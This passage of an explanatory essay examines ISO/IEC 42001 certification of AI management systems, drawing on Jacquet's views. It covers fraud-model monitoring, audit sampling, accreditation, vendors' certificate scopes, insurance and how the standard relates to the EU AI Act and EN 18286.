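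The bank also revises its risk assessment. During weeks 7 to 9 the model missed 710 frauds, 260 more than it would have missed at the bottom of the acceptable range. At an average of $400 each, the extra frauds came to $104,000, most of it lost while the bank was waiting for reports. The bank now rates new scams as more likely, sets a separate detection range for payments to new payees, and phones a daily sample of customers who have made one. It also adds a warning level at 88 per cent, which would have started the investigation a week earlier.

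An auditor could check every step of this from the records. The main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 require the bank to monitor its controls and consider corrective action if these fall short, but they do not mention a fallback. So the ready-made replacement that limited the damage here comes from Jacquet's advice and the bank's own planning.

### What monitoring misses

The bank's figures could stay within range while the model treated some customers badly. Suppose 10,000 of the genuine payments each week are from migrants sending money to family abroad, and the model blocks 8 per cent of them, or 800 payments. The rate across all genuine payments is still 0.6 per cent, well below the limit, but these customers are about 18 times as likely as others to have a payment blocked. The bank would notice only if it broke the figures down by type of payment, and ISO/IEC 42001 lets it decide what to measure.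 The best remedy in the standards is to consult the people affected, as ISO/IEC 23894 recommends, because those customers already know about the problem.

A performance range also suits frequent, measurable failures better than rare, severe ones. Detection rates drift over weeks, which gives the bank time to react, but a system may show no decline before a single disastrous error. ISO 31000 says that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify and suggests combining several techniques.

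Human oversight is the usual way to catch what the numbers don't capture, but Jacquet is less confident about it. Asked on the podcast which strategic risks of AI governments underrated, Jacquet named "nudging and oversight". People have long trusted computers too readily, as they did with ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a therapist. AI can now choose words that steer people without their noticing. Jacquet gives an example from law. If an AI system puts a client's chance of winning at 1 per cent, few lawyers will take the case, and it is unclear how anyone would challenge the figure. An overseer nudged in this way may approve the system's mistakes.

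This affects the fallback, because staff who have accepted the model's scores for a year may be out of practice when they have to judge payments themselves. ISO/IEC 23894 warns about this loss of expertise. Jacquet's remedies are time to think and well-designed points at which people can intervene, though Jacquet admits there is no "silver bullet". A bank could at least measure the problem by adding known frauds with low scores to the review queue and counting how many its staff catch.

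### Frontier models

In early 2026, Jacquet described "a little bit of a conflict" between safety research on frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time, and the daily risk management of companies that use AI. Government safety institutes do much of this research. Jacquet praised it but wanted it in a form that risk managers could understand and apply. For example, a company needs to turn research on stopping models from producing child sexual abuse material into its own checks before it adopts a model. Jacquet hoped that researchers and risk managers would cooperate and saw a small start in international forums.

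Jacquet added that this was not about AGI (artificial general intelligence, which would match people across most intellectual work) and said, "I am personally not a believer in AGI". By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which makes her remark harder to defend than it was early in the year.

The case for joining AI safety research and risk management holds even without AGI. A bank that rents a frontier model usually has to rely on the developer to investigate faults and retrain the model, which the bank could do itself with a fraud model it had built. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 advises organisations to obtain adequate documentation from their AI suppliers and to require corrective action when a system does not perform as intended. Safety research could reach risk managers this way if developers include their test results and customers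 have enough bargaining power to insist on fixes.

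## What certification shows, and who relies on it

A bank that rents an AI model normally can't inspect the developer's risk records, but it can ask whether an independent body has done so and issued a certificate. The certificate's value depends on who carried out the audit and what it covered.

### How an organisation gets certified

ISO publishes the standard but does not check whether anyone follows it. ISO states that no organisation can be "certified by ISO", and it lets nobody use its logo to advertise a certificate. Independent certification bodies, usually private companies, carry out the audits. The organisation that wants a certificate chooses one of these bodies and pays it. LSTI, a French certification body, describes a three-year cycle:

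1. The organisation sets up its AI management system, runs an internal audit and holds a management review.
2. In stage 1 of the certification audit, the auditors review its documents.
3. In stage 2, they check whether the organisation works as the documents describe.
4. If it passes, it receives a certificate that lasts three years.
5. The auditors return for a surveillance audit in each of the next two years.
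6. At the end of the third year, a full audit starts a new cycle.

The hypothetical hiring firm, for example, had a rule that every update to its screening tool needs a fairness test. In stage 1, the auditors would confirm that the rule exists, and in stage 2 they would ask for the test results from several updates.

Auditors would probably not check every update. Suppose the tool had 50 updates in a year and the auditors pick 10 at random. If one update went live untested, they have a 20 per cent chance of finding it. If five did, the chance of finding at least one rises to 69 per cent. An audit is therefore more likely to catch a repeated failure than a single one. One certifier, EY CertifyPoint (2026), acknowledges the "inherent limitations of sample-based certification assessments" in a quality-management certificate and disclaims any assurance about the certified organisation's performance.

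### Who checks the auditors

An accreditation body assesses certification bodies and formally recognises the competent ones. Accreditation is optional. ISO advises organisations to check whether a certifier is accredited, but adds that one without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable. The British Standards Institution (BSI, 2025) warned of a possible "wild west" of unchecked or unaccredited auditors. BSI sells certification and had just gained accreditation, so it also had a commercial reason to say this.

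BSI was the first body that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredited to certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. BSI announced the accreditation on 17 November 2025, though sources often date it to January 2026, and BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reported it on 27 January. UKAS assessed BSI's technical capability and management system during and after a pilot. The pilot included assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India that UKAS witnessed, meaning it watched a certifier at work. In an earlier update, UKAS listed seven certification bodies close to finishing the first round, with 12 more applying.

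Other countries moved sooner. BSI already had Dutch accreditation, and Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that it held a certificate from Schellman, a certifier with American accreditation. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that audit AI management systems, did not come out until July 2025. Auditors for the earliest certificates therefore had only the general rules for certifying management systems, in ISO/IEC 17021-1, to follow.

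ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) adds requirements for auditors' technical knowledge of AI. To help keep auditors independent, it also bars a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out their internal audits, even under another name. The certifier may teach public courses as long as the content is generic.

ISO/IEC 42006 also has binding rules on audit time. LSTI uses them to set its prices. It starts from the number of people who work on AI and the client's role, then adjusts for the number of AI systems, their risk and the laws that apply. Without such rules, certifiers could compete by offering shorter and cheaper audits. Even with them, certifiers have a reason to be lenient, because a client who expects to fail can choose another certifier. Accreditation is the main check on this, so buyers should be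 warier of unaccredited certificates than ISO's mild wording suggests.

### What the certificates cover

Each certificate has a scope, which can be narrow. ServiceNow, a business software company, says in a footnote that its certificate covers the management system behind its ServiceNow AI products, "in the role of an AI producer and AI provider". On this wording, the certificate covers AI that ServiceNow makes and supplies, but not AI it might use to screen its own job applicants. The certificate refers to version 1.0 of the statement of applicability, dated 22 August 2025, and a buyer has to ask for that document to find out which controls the company left out.

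Other companies describe their scopes as follows:

- **Amazon Web Services (AWS):** Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe, in the certification announced in November 2024, according to Patil, in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*.
- **Anthropic:** its AI management system. Anthropic lists the certificate on a help page about commercial products, such as Claude for Work.
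- **Google:** Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, according to its page on ISO/IEC 42001.
- **Microsoft:** Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, according to Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*. A Microsoft blog post adds Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot.
- **OpenAI:** its consumer and business AI products and models, as a producer and provider, according to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*.
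- **Oracle:** its "AI services portfolio", according to Menhinick and Faini (2026), in *Advancing Responsible AI for Enterprise Customers (Oracle ISO/IEC 42001 Certification)*.

CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, also names IBM as a holder.

A supplier's certificate does not extend to its customers. Microsoft tells customers that they can use its certificate in their own assessment, but that an assessor must still examine their organisation and how they have set up Copilot. Menhinick and Faini are more generous, writing that Oracle's customers "inherit key elements of the management system". Microsoft's version is safer to rely on, because even a well-run supplier cannot stop a customer from using a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants.

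A certificate does not guarantee good outputs either. CEPA points out that it does not mean that ChatGPT will always be accurate, that nobody can misuse Claude or that Gemini is free from bias. Menhinick and Faini accept that nobody can always guarantee an AI system's outputs in advance, and give this as the reason for having a management system. That is a fair argument for monitoring and correction, but a buyer who needs a low error rate still has to test the product.

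### Certifying an organisation or an AI system

Jacquet sometimes describes certification more broadly. On Technology and Security, for example, Jacquet spoke of certifying that AI systems "have the right control in place". An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor certifies the organisation's management system and will look at records from particular AI systems to do so. The certificate is therefore some evidence about those systems' controls, but it does not certify that any one of them passed a test.

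Suppose a company sells three hiring tools under one certified management system. The auditors sample the first tool and find its fairness tests in order. The third tool may still reject far too many women, and the auditors could miss this because they did not examine that tool or because the company set a weak target. To certify the third tool itself, someone would have to measure its results against a stated limit.

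According to Standards Australia, Jacquet also co-chaired a programme to certify the use of AI in lending, developed under the World Economic Forum's Global AI Action Alliance. The Responsible AI Institute gave Jacquet and the other co-chair its leadership award for this work in 2021. A programme specific to lending can include checks that would make no sense for a chatbot, such as whether applicants with the same income and debts get the same answer. This approach also fits the view of the institute's Ashley Casovan that standards should start from particular uses. The drawback is that every other use needs its own programme.

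The two kinds of certification can work together. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 explains that a separate scheme for certifying products can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating tests. A lender could then show both that it manages AI properly in general and that its loan model meets limits specific to lending, which would be stronger evidence than either certificate alone.

### Justified trust

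In Jacquet's account, certification aims for justified trust, which means giving people evidence so they can decide for themselves. This is a more modest goal than making people trust AI more, and on the podcast Jacquet credited it to American and British work. Certification also helps people who read the evidence and decide against using the AI system.

This works only if the people who have to decide get the evidence and are free to refuse. Corporate buyers are well placed to do both. Microsoft lets customers read its certificate and audit report, and Google's certificate is in a public database run by the International Accreditation Forum. A buyer that dislikes what it finds can ask for changes or choose another supplier.

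A job applicant usually has neither advantage. The employer chose the tool, and the applicant may not know it exists. For applicants, the certificate mostly shows that someone else had a chance to check. An employer could do better by publishing the pass rates of different groups and giving applicants someone to appeal to.

### Buyers, insurers and other countries

Jacquet expects certification to spread mainly through procurement, as happened with ISO/IEC 27001 in information security. There are signs of this. Several of the largest AI suppliers now hold certificates, which CEPA describes as valuable evidence for "nervous corporate customers". In a BSI survey from October 2025, 26 per cent of business leaders said their organisation was taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. But BSI earns money from certification, and an organisation can take steps to align with a standard without seeking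 certification.

The comparison with security has a weakness. A customer suffers directly when a supplier leaks its data, so it has a strong reason to ask about security before signing. When a hiring tool wrongly rejects people, though, much of the harm falls on the applicants. The employer loses some good candidates but may never find out, so it could easily treat the certificate as a formality and never open the audit report.

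Procurement rules can also shut out small suppliers. CEPA expects that large companies can absorb the cost of meeting overlapping standards, while small vendors may struggle to pay consultants and auditors. If a bank accepts only certified suppliers, a ten-person firm with an accurate, well-tested product can lose to a large firm that has a certificate but a worse product. The bank could avoid this by accepting the small firm's test results and risk records instead, but it would then have to do some of the auditor's work.

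Jacquet was more tentative about insurance. In early 2026, Jacquet said that insurers had not offered specific cover for AI and that existing policies did not mention it. If that changes, insurers will look for frameworks that help manage the risk, and organisations with good practices may find it easier to get cover.

A discount on insurance alone would probably not persuade many firms to get certified. Suppose 5 per cent of uncertified firms make an AI claim each year, at an average of $200,000. Each firm then costs the insurer an average of $10,000 a year. If the rate among certified firms is 4 per cent, each costs $8,000, so the insurer can take at most $2,000 off the premium. That is unlikely to pay for the audits and staff time. Access to cover could matter much more, especially if ordinary policies began to exclude AI. Insurers would also provide a useful test of the standard, because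 they lose money if they overrate it.

The international argument has made the most progress. Standards Australia (2024) adopted ISO/IEC 42001 on 16 February 2024, and Singapore followed. Singapore has gone further by publishing its own edition of the rules for auditors, *SS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (Singapore Standards eShop, 2025). Shared audit rules make foreign certificates easier to accept, since a Singaporean buyer can expect an auditor abroad to have followed much the same procedure.

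### Does certification change what companies do?

A company can obtain a certificate by writing down what it already does. Anthropic wrote that its certification "builds on our existing work", and Microsoft used nearly the same words. For companies like these, the audit may have mostly confirmed good practices they already had. Less careful companies could also obtain a certificate by producing the required documents shortly before the auditors arrive and ignoring them afterwards. The yearly surveillance audits make this harder, but the auditors still see only a sample.

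The certified companies' own accounts do not show whether certification reduces errors or incidents, because none compares the numbers before and after. Patil reports that AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings, which could mean that the system works well or that the audit was not very demanding. Menhinick and Faini write that the standard leads to "measurable business advantages", such as customer loyalty and efficiency, but give no measurements from Oracle.

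Even a comparison between certified and uncertified companies could mislead. Suppose 100 careful companies have two AI incidents a year each and 100 careless ones have six each. If all the careful companies get certified and nobody changes anything, certified companies will have a third as many incidents as the others, but the total will still be 800. The certificate would help buyers pick careful suppliers without making the public any safer.

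Jacquet argues that controls help organisations use AI responsibly, and this kind of sorting is not enough to show that. The best evidence would come from comparing incidents over time at companies that adopt the standard for an outside reason, such as a new demand from a large customer, with those at similar companies that faced no such demand.

### Jacquet's case against prescriptive and horizontal law

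Jacquet prefers standards partly because of doubts about legislation. Jacquet finds prescriptive law slow to adapt and is wary of horizontal law, which applies one set of rules across many sectors. Jacquet likes some parts of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, but said on the podcast that its horizontal approach makes the Act very difficult to implement alongside existing legislation. A company may have to deal with cybersecurity law, data law and AI law for a single product.

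Jacquet prefers the approach of financial regulators, who gave firms direction and updated it as the technology matured. This requires regulators who understand AI, and Jacquet considers educating them one of the main challenges, since AI affects every regulator at once. Jacquet also credits Europe for supporting its legal principles with standards, which are easier to revise than statutes.

Events have partly supported Jacquet. As CEPA notes, the EU postponed some of the Act's most demanding obligations for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028. But ISO/IEC 42001 is horizontal too, since it applies to any organisation in any sector. It causes less friction largely because it is voluntary and lets each organisation choose its controls. Because it is voluntary, a company that doesn't want to be audited can ignore it. That is a strong argument for also having a law, which can bind such companies,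 even if standards supply most of the detail.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

Europe adopted ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2023) as a European standard in March 2026, and standards bodies in 34 countries had to give it national status by September. Adoption did not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it creates no legal presumption that a company meets the Act's requirements.

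That role belongs to EN 18286, a separate standard for quality management that the European standards bodies wrote at the European Commission's request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July and called it the first standard in support of the Act's implementation. The standard follows Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. In webinar slides, BSI (2026) compared Article 17 with existing standards and found that the standards do not match its obligations as written. For example, Article 17 calls for a strategy for complying with the law, including the procedure for assessing whether a system conforms. According to BSI, neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 supplies such a strategy.

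EN 18286 now appears to have full legal effect. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published Implementing Decision 2026/2274 in the EU's Official Journal. Accounts from the summer, including CEPA's, describe that recognition as pending. Providers may still use another method, but then have to show for themselves that it satisfies Article 17.

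The Act generally treats hiring software as high-risk. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may help a supplier of such software win a contract with an Australian bank, but to sell the same product in Europe once the obligations apply, the supplier will also need a quality management system that meets Article 17 and a CE marking, which declares that the product itself meets EU requirements. LSTI considers ISO/IEC 42001 a good foundation for this work. CEPA notes that ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standard overlap but are not interchangeable. It expects that companies will probably adopt both, the ISO standard for its commercial value worldwide and the European one for the legal presumption. Jacquet's hope that a supplier can prepare once for several countries is therefore only partly met in Europe. The supplier can reuse many of its records, but it has to meet a second set of requirements, and its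 ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will not prove that it has done so.
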